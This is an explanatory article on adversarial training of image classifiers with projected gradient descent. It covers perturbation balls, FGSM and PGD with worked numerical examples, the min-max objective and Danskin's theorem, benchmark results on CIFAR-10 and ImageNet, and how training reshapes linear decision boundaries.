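# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and how well its robustness survives changes in the attack or the noise

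## Adversarial examples, the perturbation ball and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training aims to make a neural network harder to fool by training it on inputs that an attack has altered slightly to raise the network's error. Each altered input keeps its correct label. Training thus minimises the loss on inputs that were first altered to maximise it. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes a series of small changes to an input and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Researchers have studied adversarial training mostly in image classification. *Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization* (Sun, Sinha and Zhang, 2023) describes the plain PGD form as still the default choice in most settings, despite many proposed improvements.

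An image classifier maps pixel values to one of a fixed list of labels. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). A neural network classifier turns these numbers into a probability for every class and predicts the most probable one. Its loss on an image measures how badly the probabilities fit the true label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Cross-entropy is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

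Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss on fixed images. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Both use gradients to choose the adjustments. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, and each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Where the number is negative, lowering the pixel value raises the loss. An attacker who knows the weights can compute the whole list in one backward pass through the network, with the same routine that training uses for the weights.

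An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In OpenAI's introductory example, a small calculated change makes a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and for every network they studied, they always found one that was hard to see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data, so an attacker without one network's weights can often compute the change on another.

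Such changes are very different from ordinary noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with changes whose standard deviation was about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but 51% were still classified correctly. The changes can also survive printing and photography. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images and photographed the prints with a phone, and the network misclassified a large fraction of the photographs.

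Kurakin and colleagues call every image that their attacks produce "adversarial", even when the attack fails and the network still classifies the image correctly. Under the stricter definition above, an image from a failed attack is not an adversarial example. Measures of robustness count how often attacks fail.

### The perturbation ball

Testing a defence against slightly altered inputs requires a definition of "slightly". The perturbation set contains all the changes an attacker may make to an input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use it to formalise the attacker's power. The set is usually defined by a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and a radius ε (epsilon), which is the largest size allowed. The inputs that these changes can produce form a ball around the original input.

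Three norms are common. Suppose an attacker changes the values of an image's three grey pixels from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 146, 200), a change of (3, −4, 0).

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, here 4.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the changes without their signs, 3 + 4 = 7.

The choice of norm decides which alterations count as small, as two further changes to the same image show:

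| Change | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| (7, 7, 7) | 7 | 12.1 | 21 |
| (0, 0, 9) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An l-infinity ball of radius 8 contains the perturbation that adds 7 to every pixel, but not the one that adds 9 to a single pixel. An l2 ball of radius 10 contains the second perturbation but not the first.

Most work on adversarial training uses the l-infinity ball, with a radius of 8 for CIFAR-10, or 8/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attack may then change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by at most 8. The ball is a convenient but crude stand-in for "looks the same to a person". A small rotation, for example, leaves a picture recognisable but can change many pixel values by far more than 8. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, use the l-infinity ball but note that robustness inside it is not the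 end goal of secure machine learning.

### One step and many steps

Finding the highest loss inside the ball is hard for a neural network, so attackers approximate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed treating the loss as a straight slope across the whole ball. On a straight slope, the rise in loss is a sum over all pixel values, in which each term multiplies the gradient entry by the change to that value. If no value may move by more than ε, every term is largest when its value moves by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack of one step as long as the radius:

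x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In the formula, x is the original input, y its true label, θ the weights, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a weak influence on the loss moves as far as one with a strong influence.

A linear model helps explain why small changes do so much damage. If it has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the most harmful change in the l-infinity ball shifts the output by ε·m·n. With a radius of 8 and 3,072 inputs, that is 24,576m, although no pixel value changes by more than 8. If the signs of the changes are random, their contributions mostly cancel. For weights of similar size, the typical shift is then ε·m·√n, or about 443m, which is one fifty-fifth of the largest shift.

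FGSM is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and a radius of 0.25 (pixels between 0 and 1) raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. But deep networks behave linearly only in patches, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* assumes that the patch around an input is large enough for the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found significant non-linearity even within a small perturbation, with more along the FGSM direction than along random directions. FGSM often succeeds anyway, but the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide at the edge of the ball, where a full-length step ends.

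The remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this in their basic iterative method, which starts at the original image and moves every pixel value by 1 at each step. They compared it with FGSM on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at radii from 2 to 128. Even at the smallest radius, FGSM cut the network's accuracy by half. At radii below 48, the iterative method lowered accuracy further, using finer changes within the same balls.

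Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point, and the combination is what most researchers now mean by PGD. In an l-infinity ball it runs as follows:

1. Add to every pixel value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and keep only its signs.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size α (alpha) in the direction of its sign.
4. Wherever a value now lies more than ε from its original, set it back to the limit. Do the same for values below 0 or above 255.
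5. Repeat from the second instruction for the chosen number of steps.

In symbols, with xᵗ for the image after t steps,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))]

where Π stands for projection: it replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside. For the l-infinity ball this means clipping each pixel separately. For an l2 ball, projection shrinks the whole change until its length equals the radius. The word "descent" is a little misleading, since the attack climbs the loss. It is descent on the negative of the loss.

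For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a radius of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps. For MNIST they used a radius of 0.3, a step size of 0.01 and forty steps. In both cases the steps add up to more than the radius (14 against 8, and 0.4 against 0.3), so a search from the centre can reach the edge of the ball. Tramèr and colleagues give the general rule that the step size should be at least ε/k for k steps. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter with working code, describes FGSM as the special case of PGD with one step, a step size equal to the radius and no random start. The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps.

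PGD usually starts from a random point because the gradient at the original image can be misleading. Tramèr and colleagues examined networks trained on single-step attacks and found that the loss curved so sharply close to each data point that the gradient there was nearly useless as a guide to the rest of the ball. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient was enough to avoid this problem. Their randomised version of FGSM uses part of the radius for the random step and the rest for the gradient step, so the total stays within ε. The name PGD does not always refer to the same attack, however. Sun and colleagues define it with no random start and with the raw gradient instead of its signs.

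### Two steps by hand

Take an image of two pixels, with values (120, 60), and attack it with a radius of 8 and a step size of 2. Let u be the change to the left pixel and v the change to the right pixel, and suppose that the loss, up to a constant, is

L = 6u − 3v + uv

The gradient entry is 6 + v for the left pixel and u − 3 for the right pixel. Each entry depends on the other pixel, so the slope varies inside the ball. L is 0 at the original image. Suppose the network misclassifies the image once L exceeds 50, and the random start is the change (5, −3).

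| Stage | Change (u, v) | Pixel values | Gradient | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | (5, −3) | (125, 57) | (3, 2) | 24 |
| After step 1 | (7, −1) | (127, 59) | (5, 4) | 38 |
| Step 2, before projection | (9, 1) | (129, 61) | not needed | 60 |
| Step 2, after projection | (8, 1) | (128, 61) | (7, 5) | 53 |

Both gradient entries are positive at the start, so both pixels rise by 2. The entries are positive again at the new point, and the second step raises the left pixel to 129. This is 9 above its original value and outside the ball, so projection returns it to 128. The right pixel is well within its limits and stays at 61. L is now 53, so the image is an adversarial example. Four more steps would bring the right pixel to its limit as well, at the corner (8, 8), where L reaches 88, its highest value in the ball.

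FGSM does far worse on this image. The gradient at the original pixels is (6, −3), so FGSM moves to the corner (8, −8), where L is only 8. It moves the right pixel the wrong way because the slope of L with respect to that pixel turns positive once the left pixel has risen by more than 3. An attack that computes the gradient only once cannot detect this change.

PGD can also miss the point of highest loss. From a random start at (−2, −7), the gradient is (−1, −5), and the next steps lead to the corner (−8, −8), where L stops at 40. That corner is a local maximum because every small move from it that stays inside the ball lowers the loss, but the loss is much higher in the opposite corner. Attackers therefore often run PGD from several random starts and keep the most damaging result.

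### The set and the search

All of these runs searched the same ball. The network, the image and the perturbation set determine whether the ball contains an adversarial example, but whether an attack finds one also depends on how it searches.

Robust accuracy, the usual measure of a defence, mixes the two. It is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack with named settings. For a test set containing only the two-pixel image, robust accuracy would be 100% under FGSM and 0% under PGD from the start at (5, −3). The dependence on the attack is milder in real networks. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD correctly classified 87.3% of test images when they were unaltered, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps, with a radius of 8 for both attacks. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist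 within the ball, robust accuracy under any one attack is an upper limit on accuracy against a perfect attacker with the same ball.

Five quantities are easy to confuse in this setting, partly because most of them come in units of pixel values:

| Quantity | What it determines | Does it change the set of allowed inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Radius (ε) | How far an altered input may lie from the original | Yes |
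| Step size (α) | How far each pixel value moves in one step | No, only the search |
| Number of steps | How long the search continues | No, only the search |
| Noise of the random start | Where in the ball the search begins | No, only the search |
| Noise added by the world | How a camera, the weather or file compression alters the input | No, but it can carry an input outside the set |

FGSM uses the same value for the radius and the step size, which may be why people confuse them, but PGD sets them separately. Doubling the step size in the worked example from 2 to 4 would change the path of the search, but the left pixel would still have to end between 112 and 128. Doubling the radius would let it end anywhere from 104 to 136, so the attack could return images outside the original ball. The step size can still have a large effect on the measured result. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019)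 describe iterative attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to it. In adversarial training, the search settings also determine which points of the ball the network learns from.

The noise used for the random start always lies within the radius, and the gradient steps that follow make the final image far from random. Real-world noise, by contrast, isn't guided by a gradient and can exceed the radius. For example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 changes about a third of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by more than 8. This puts the image outside the l-infinity ball of radius 8, even though the typical change per pixel is about as large as the ball allows. Uniform noise between −8 and 8 stays inside the ball, but the calculation for the linear model suggests that a random point in the ball is usually a weak attack.

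Training on random noise also gives almost no protection against FGSM, even though the noisy images are permissible inputs for an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained several networks on MNIST and attacked them with FGSM. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, and training on FGSM examples reduced this to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise instead, the error rate was 86.2% if the noise added or subtracted ε at every pixel, and 90.4% if each change was drawn uniformly between those limits.

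Resistance to one kind of perturbation is therefore not guaranteed to carry over to another, even when both lie within the same ball. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* nevertheless recommends trying many different attacks within the ball used in training, and treats tests with a different perturbation set as largely irrelevant, since the network was trained against only one. This is a reasonable way to judge whether training has met its own objective. It is less useful to someone deploying a classifier, who also needs to know what other perturbations the network resists, because attackers choose their own settings and camera noise isn't limited to a set radius.

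## The min-max training problem and the case for PGD as its attack

Judging adversarial training by its own objective requires an exact statement of that objective. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the perturbation set, δ is a change from that set, and E is the average over images x with their labels y. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on one image. The outer minimum is the lowest average of these losses that any weights θ can achieve. Problems of this form, called min-max or saddle-point problems, have a long history in robust optimisation, which Mądry and colleagues trace to the statistician Abraham Wald.

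The min-max objective can rank networks differently from the ordinary objective. Suppose network A has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 3.0 on the worst alterations in the ball, and network B has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. A is better by the ordinary objective, but B is better by the min-max objective.

A low min-max value would guarantee robustness, because the maximum covers every change in S, however an attacker finds it. With cross-entropy, if the highest loss in an image's ball is below 0.69 (the negative logarithm of one half), the true class has more than half of the probability everywhere in the ball, and no allowed change can fool the network. If the highest losses averaged 0.07 over all images, at most about a tenth of them could be open to attack.

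A high loss, however, doesn't always mean a wrong prediction. Suppose one alteration lowers the probability of the true class to 0.35 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. The prediction is still correct, with a loss of 1.05. Another alteration leaves the true class with 0.45 and gives one other class 0.55, which makes the prediction wrong even though the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximised the loss perfectly would choose the first alteration and miss the adversarial example. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticise the min-max form, in which attacker and defender compete over the same loss, and propose an alternative built on classification error. They also associate the min-max form with robust overfitting, in which test error under attack rises late in training while training error under the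 same attack keeps falling.

### One training iteration

Nobody can solve either half of the problem exactly for a large network. Finding the worst change in an l-infinity ball is already NP-hard for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. PGD adversarial training therefore alternates between an approximate attack and a small improvement of the weights. One iteration runs as follows:

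1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Start each image at a random point of its ball and run PGD for k steps.
3. Treat the altered images as ordinary training data and compute their average loss, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step against it.
5. Discard the altered images, which targeted the old weights, and draw the next batch.

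With x′ᵢ for the altered version of the i-th image, B for the number of images in the batch and η for the learning rate, the fourth instruction is

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · Σᵢ ∇_θ L(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ)

An ordinary training iteration computes one gradient per image, while one with a k-step PGD attack computes k + 1. The seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 therefore needs eight gradients per image, and their forty-step attack on MNIST needs 41. An attack step takes somewhat less computation than a weight update because it can skip the gradient for the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for an iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one. Mądry and colleagues saved some computation by running PGD only once per image in each iteration,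 since training passes over the data many times and each image gets a new random start on every pass.

Training on FGSM examples would need only two gradients per image, but at a radius of 8 it did not protect against PGD. The larger CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM and none under seven-step PGD.

### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

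The weight update treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst alteration usually changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this still yields the correct gradient. If exactly one alteration δ* maximises the loss, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss with δ held at δ*.

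A model with one weight θ and one pixel shows why. Let δ be the change to the pixel, limited to a radius of 8, and let the loss be θδ − δ²/2. At θ = 3, the worst change is δ = 3, and the loss is 4.5. If θ rises to 3.1, the worst δ also becomes 3.1, and the loss rises to 4.805. With δ held at 3, the loss would be 4.8, so the shift in δ accounts for only 0.005 of the 0.305 increase. That share shrinks towards zero as the change in θ gets smaller, because the loss is flat in δ at its maximum.

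The theorem requires the perturbation set to be closed and bounded, and the ball is both. It also requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to vary continuously. Many networks violate this condition because they use rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero and so have a kink at zero, or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values. Finally, the theorem requires a true maximum, whereas PGD returns whatever point it reaches on its last step.

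Mądry and colleagues argue that neither violation matters much. The kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should practically never land on one. If the attack finds only a local maximum, they shrink the perturbation set to a region in which that maximum is the highest point. The result is weaker because the theorem then covers only an attacker confined to that region, and the loss can still rise elsewhere in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, but describes the resulting robustness as good in practice, at least within the perturbation set used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is more cautious, warning that the weight update can be misleading if the attack stops far below the true maximum, and that people usually stop the attack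 early.

A more serious problem arises when several changes share the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary from the theorem, which says that a small step against the gradient at any one of these changes lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows that a step along the gradient raises this loss, but that doesn't imply that a step against it lowers the loss. Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, based a different method on what they call a correct interpretation of the theorem. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), they argue that the best update depends on all of the worst-case changes, and that an update based on only one can make the network less robust.

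Two weights, a and b, are enough to show the failure. Suppose the ball contains two harmful changes, P and Q, with losses

P: 1 + a + 2b
Q: 1 + a − 2b

Both losses are 1 when a and b are 0. If the attack finds P, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of 0.1 against it moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.2). P's loss falls to 0.5, but Q's rises to 1.3, so the worst-case loss increases. Lowering a alone to −0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

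The example also suggests why training can succeed despite this. In the next iteration Q has the higher loss. If the attack finds Q, a step against its gradient moves the weights to (−0.2, 0), where both losses are 0.8, because the harmful parts of the two updates cancel. Fresh random starts and large numbers of images may have a similar effect in real training, though nothing guarantees it. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied an idealised version in which attacker and defender alternate best responses to each other. They proved that even for a linear classifier this process may never converge, although a unique and robust equilibrium exists.

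Experiments support PGD more than the theory does. In Mądry and colleagues' training runs, the loss on attacked images fell steadily. Latorre and colleagues found that their corrected method, Danskin's Descent Direction, was more stable than PGD and raised robustness on CIFAR-10 faster early in training. But PGD did better on networks that combine rectified linear units with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using statistics of the current batch. Latorre and colleagues note that current theory cannot explain this.

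### The argument that PGD is a universal attack

Even a sound weight update is only as good as the attack that supplies its images. If PGD regularly missed the worst points of the ball, training would leave those points undefended. Mądry and colleagues argued that this is unlikely for attackers who rely on gradients. Their argument has four parts:

1. From different random starts, PGD reaches many separate local maxima of the loss.
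2. The loss is nearly the same at all of them.
3. Other attacks that use only gradients should therefore find nothing much worse.
4. A network that resists PGD should therefore resist those attacks too.

Mądry and colleagues found fairly direct evidence that the maxima are separate. The end points of different PGD runs on the same image were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be on average, and the changes to the image were nearly at right angles to one another. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two separate peaks, but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the harmful changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM's changes never do.

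They compared the heights of the peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of ten images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This held for ordinarily trained networks and for adversarially trained ones, whose losses were much lower. The clustering is good evidence that another restart will seldom find a much higher peak.

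But ten images are a small sample, and the experiment could record only the peaks that PGD reached. An l-infinity ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, so even 100,000 starts cover very little of it. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much higher maxima may exist, and claim only that gradient-based methods will struggle to find them. PGD's final loss values don't have to cluster. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, PGD could end at a loss of 40 or climb towards 88, depending on where it started.

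Small differences in loss can also determine whether an attack succeeds. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, forty-step PGD left 93.2% of test images correctly classified after one random start and 90.4% after twenty. Most images gave the same result from every start, but for nearly 3% of test images, the attack failed from the first start and succeeded from a later one.

The claim about other attacks is easier to test, because anyone can run a new attack on an old network. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network using a different loss function, developed by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The network's accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% under their strongest PGD attack. They also published their code and invited others to break the networks. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and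 colleagues tested the networks with attacks that need no manual tuning. Accuracy under individual attacks was between 44.3% and 46.0% on CIFAR-10 and between 89.8% and 93.7% on MNIST. Three years of work on attacks had lowered the CIFAR-10 figure by only a point or two. Croce and colleagues describe these networks as widely accepted defences that have withstood many thorough evaluations.

These tests support the conjecture for networks trained with PGD, but they don't show that every network on which PGD fails is robust. Some defences cause gradient masking, in which gradients vanish or become misleading, and PGD then fails even though many adversarial examples exist. An attacker who uses no gradients, or who copies adversarial examples from another network, may still find them. The conjecture doesn't cover such attackers because it assumes an attacker limited to one class of methods. Mądry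 and colleagues compare this limit to the assumption in cryptography that an adversary has limited computing time.

They nevertheless wrote of "guaranteed" robustness, which is stronger than the argument allows. The loss that PGD finds can never exceed the true maximum, so training reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial training can therefore provide no guarantee, and that its robustness can only be measured with known attacks. A guarantee requires a different technique, such as building a network whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. In such a network, a large enough lead for the winning class proves that no input change below a certain size can change the prediction.

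Finally, the whole argument concerns a single ball. The restarts began inside it, projection kept the search there, and the comparison with other attacks held the radius and norm fixed. Even if the conjecture were true without exception, a network that resisted PGD at a radius of 8, and therefore all gradient-based attacks at that radius, could still fail on images outside the ball.

### The results of 2017 and the effect of network size

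For MNIST, PGD training at a radius of 0.3 produced a network with 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits. Its accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack tested (one that uses full knowledge of the weights), which ran PGD for 100 steps from each of twenty random starts. The same architecture with ordinary training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

The CIFAR-10 results were much weaker. At a radius of 8/255, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. With ordinary training, the same architecture scored 95.2% and 3.5%. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by about 42 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 8 points. Mądry and colleagues called the level of robustness "still far from satisfactory".

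MNIST's simplicity may explain part of the difference between the two datasets. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of the robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters cut off pixel values below a threshold, which erases small changes to dark pixels. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so they lose little detail this way, but colour photographs would lose much of theirs. Thresholds alone were not enough even for MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

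Network size mattered more in PGD training than in ordinary training. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network (two filters in the first layer, four in the second and 64 units after that) and kept doubling it. Small networks could learn to classify unaltered digits, but under PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. The objective helps explain why. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, whatever the input, has a loss of 2.3 on every image, and no attack can raise it. If a small network can't be both accurate and stable, this may be the lowest worst-case loss it can reach. As the networks grew, the loss under attack fell.

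On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. After PGD training, the wider version was 7.9 points more accurate on unaltered images (87.3% against 79.4%) but only 2.1 points more accurate under twenty-step PGD (45.8% against 43.7%). They argued that robust classification needs a larger network because the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, must be more complicated to separate the balls of allowed perturbations around the images than to separate the images alone.

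### The baseline and its current standing

PGD adversarial training became the baseline partly because so many other defences failed. Brau and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a new defence works against known attacks but weakens under stronger or merely better-tuned ones. Detectors, denoisers and input transformations have all followed this pattern. PGD training also had a precise objective, worked with almost any architecture, and had public networks on which others could test their attacks.

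By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, many with robustness figures that were hard to compare. Croce and colleagues created RobustBench, a public ranking of networks, all tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. They set the l-infinity radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They also excluded networks that have zero gradients, act randomly or run an optimisation procedure for each prediction, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making a network much more robust.

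The best CIFAR-10 network in the model tables of Croce and colleagues, from the 2024 work of Bartoldson and colleagues, has an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The best ImageNet network reaches 78.62% on unaltered images and 59.68% under attack. Progress on the ranking has slowed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, none published after 2024, and Brau and colleagues still gave the CIFAR-10 record as 74% in October 2026.

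A model's ranking can depend on the attack used to test it. MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, ranks second on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy is 73.10% in the RobustBench tables, but Bunzel reports 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. The figures probably differ because RobustBench also records results from other attacks when they are lower than AutoAttack's.

A few entries from the CIFAR-10 table help separate the causes of progress. All the networks are WideResNets. The first number in each name is the depth in layers, and the second is the width as a multiple of a basic version's width.

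| Year | Network | Images added to the training set | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | Generated images | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | Images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
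| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Data made the largest difference. In 2020, extra images raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points with the same architecture. Synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, later replaced them, and robust accuracy rose another 4.6 points between 2021 and 2023 as methods moved to a better generator. Network size contributed less, with a difference of 2.7 points between the two networks from 2021. On ImageNet, the leading method gains 3.8 points when it uses the large rather than the base version of Swin, a vision transformer.

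Bartoldson and colleagues still trained the record network on PGD examples, using ten steps of 2/255 and a loss function called TRADES, which balances performance on altered and unaltered images. They differed from earlier work in how much data and computation they used. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a very large number for a dataset of small images in ten classes. Later work has made smaller gains with less computation. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used the internal representations of a diffusion model as an additional training signal, which raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.86% under attack and from 92.44% to 93.17% on unaltered images.

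Robust networks are still less accurate on unperturbed images than conventionally trained ones. Bunzel compared networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks were on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best conventional classifier, which reaches 99.5%.

To estimate how far more computation could carry the method, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss,

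L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants (α here is unrelated to the step size). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E remains, and it depends on the quality of the images. Even with perfect images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Getting there would take around 10³⁰ operations, or roughly a billion times the computation behind the current record.

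Human performance appears to level off at about the same point. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their original labels, so a person would also get them "wrong". For example, a horse altered within the allowed 8/255 may no longer look like a horse. The ball itself is the source of these errors, because the min-max problem requires the original label for every image inside it.

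## How adversarial training changes the decision boundary

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact worst-case perturbation within the ball, so researchers can track how the decision boundary changes as the training radius grows without using PGD. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers have to measure how far the boundaries lie from the data and how sharply they bend.

### The linear case

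A linear classifier for two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, computes w·x + b, where w·x multiplies each value in the input x by its weight in w and adds the results, and b is a constant. It predicts class 1 if the total is positive and class −1 if it is negative, so its boundary is the flat surface where the total is zero. The score of the true class is y(w·x + b), which is positive whenever the prediction is correct.

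As with FGSM, the worst change in an l-infinity ball of radius ε moves every value by the full ε. A value with weight wᵢ then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and the worst-case score is

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm of the weights, their sum without signs. The loss falls as the score rises, so the highest loss in the ball is the loss at this reduced score. With the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, the min-max problem becomes

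min over w, b of E[ log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))) ]

The formula has no inner maximum, so training becomes an ordinary minimisation that penalises the weights more heavily as the radius ε grows. The worst-case score reaches zero when ε equals y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₁, so this is the margin, the distance from an input to the boundary, in the l-infinity norm.

We can also think of adversarial training of a linear model as ordinary training on classes that lie closer together. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) proves a version of this for attacks on a single informative coordinate. In that setting, the classifier with the largest worst-case margin is the one that ordinary margin maximisation would find after moving every training point towards the other class by the training radius.

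### One strong feature and a thousand weak ones

Suppose every input from class 1 is (1, 0.05, …, 0.05), with one strong feature and 1,000 weak ones, and every input from class −1 is its negative. By symmetry, the bias b is zero. Multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply the score by ten without moving the boundary, so we compare only weight vectors of unit length (in the l2 norm).

With positive weights, the worst-case score is the sum of wᵢ(μᵢ − ε), where μᵢ is the value of feature i. The attack in effect reduces the value of every feature by ε. A feature with a value below ε would lower the worst-case score, so it should get no weight. The best weights for the other features are proportional to what is left of their values:

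wᵢ ∝ max(μᵢ − ε, 0)

Ordinary training (ε = 0) gives weights proportional to (1, 0.05, …, 0.05). The strong feature contributes 1 to the score, and the weak ones together contribute 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5. The weights sum to 51, so the classifier fails at a radius of 3.5/51 = 0.069. The same calculation for other training radii gives the following results.

| Training radius | Weight of the strong feature | Weight of each weak feature | Radius at which the classifier fails |
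|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.069 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.094 |
| 0.045 | 0.955 | 0.005 | 0.202 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 |

Training with a radius of 0.03 makes the classifier rely less on the weak features, but an attack of radius 0.1 still defeats it. After training with a radius of 0.1, the classifier ignores the weak features, so an attacker must cancel the strong feature, which takes a radius of 1.0. The boundary passes through the origin in every case, but compared with ordinary training, it turns by about 25 degrees for a training radius of 0.03 and about 58 degrees for 0.1.

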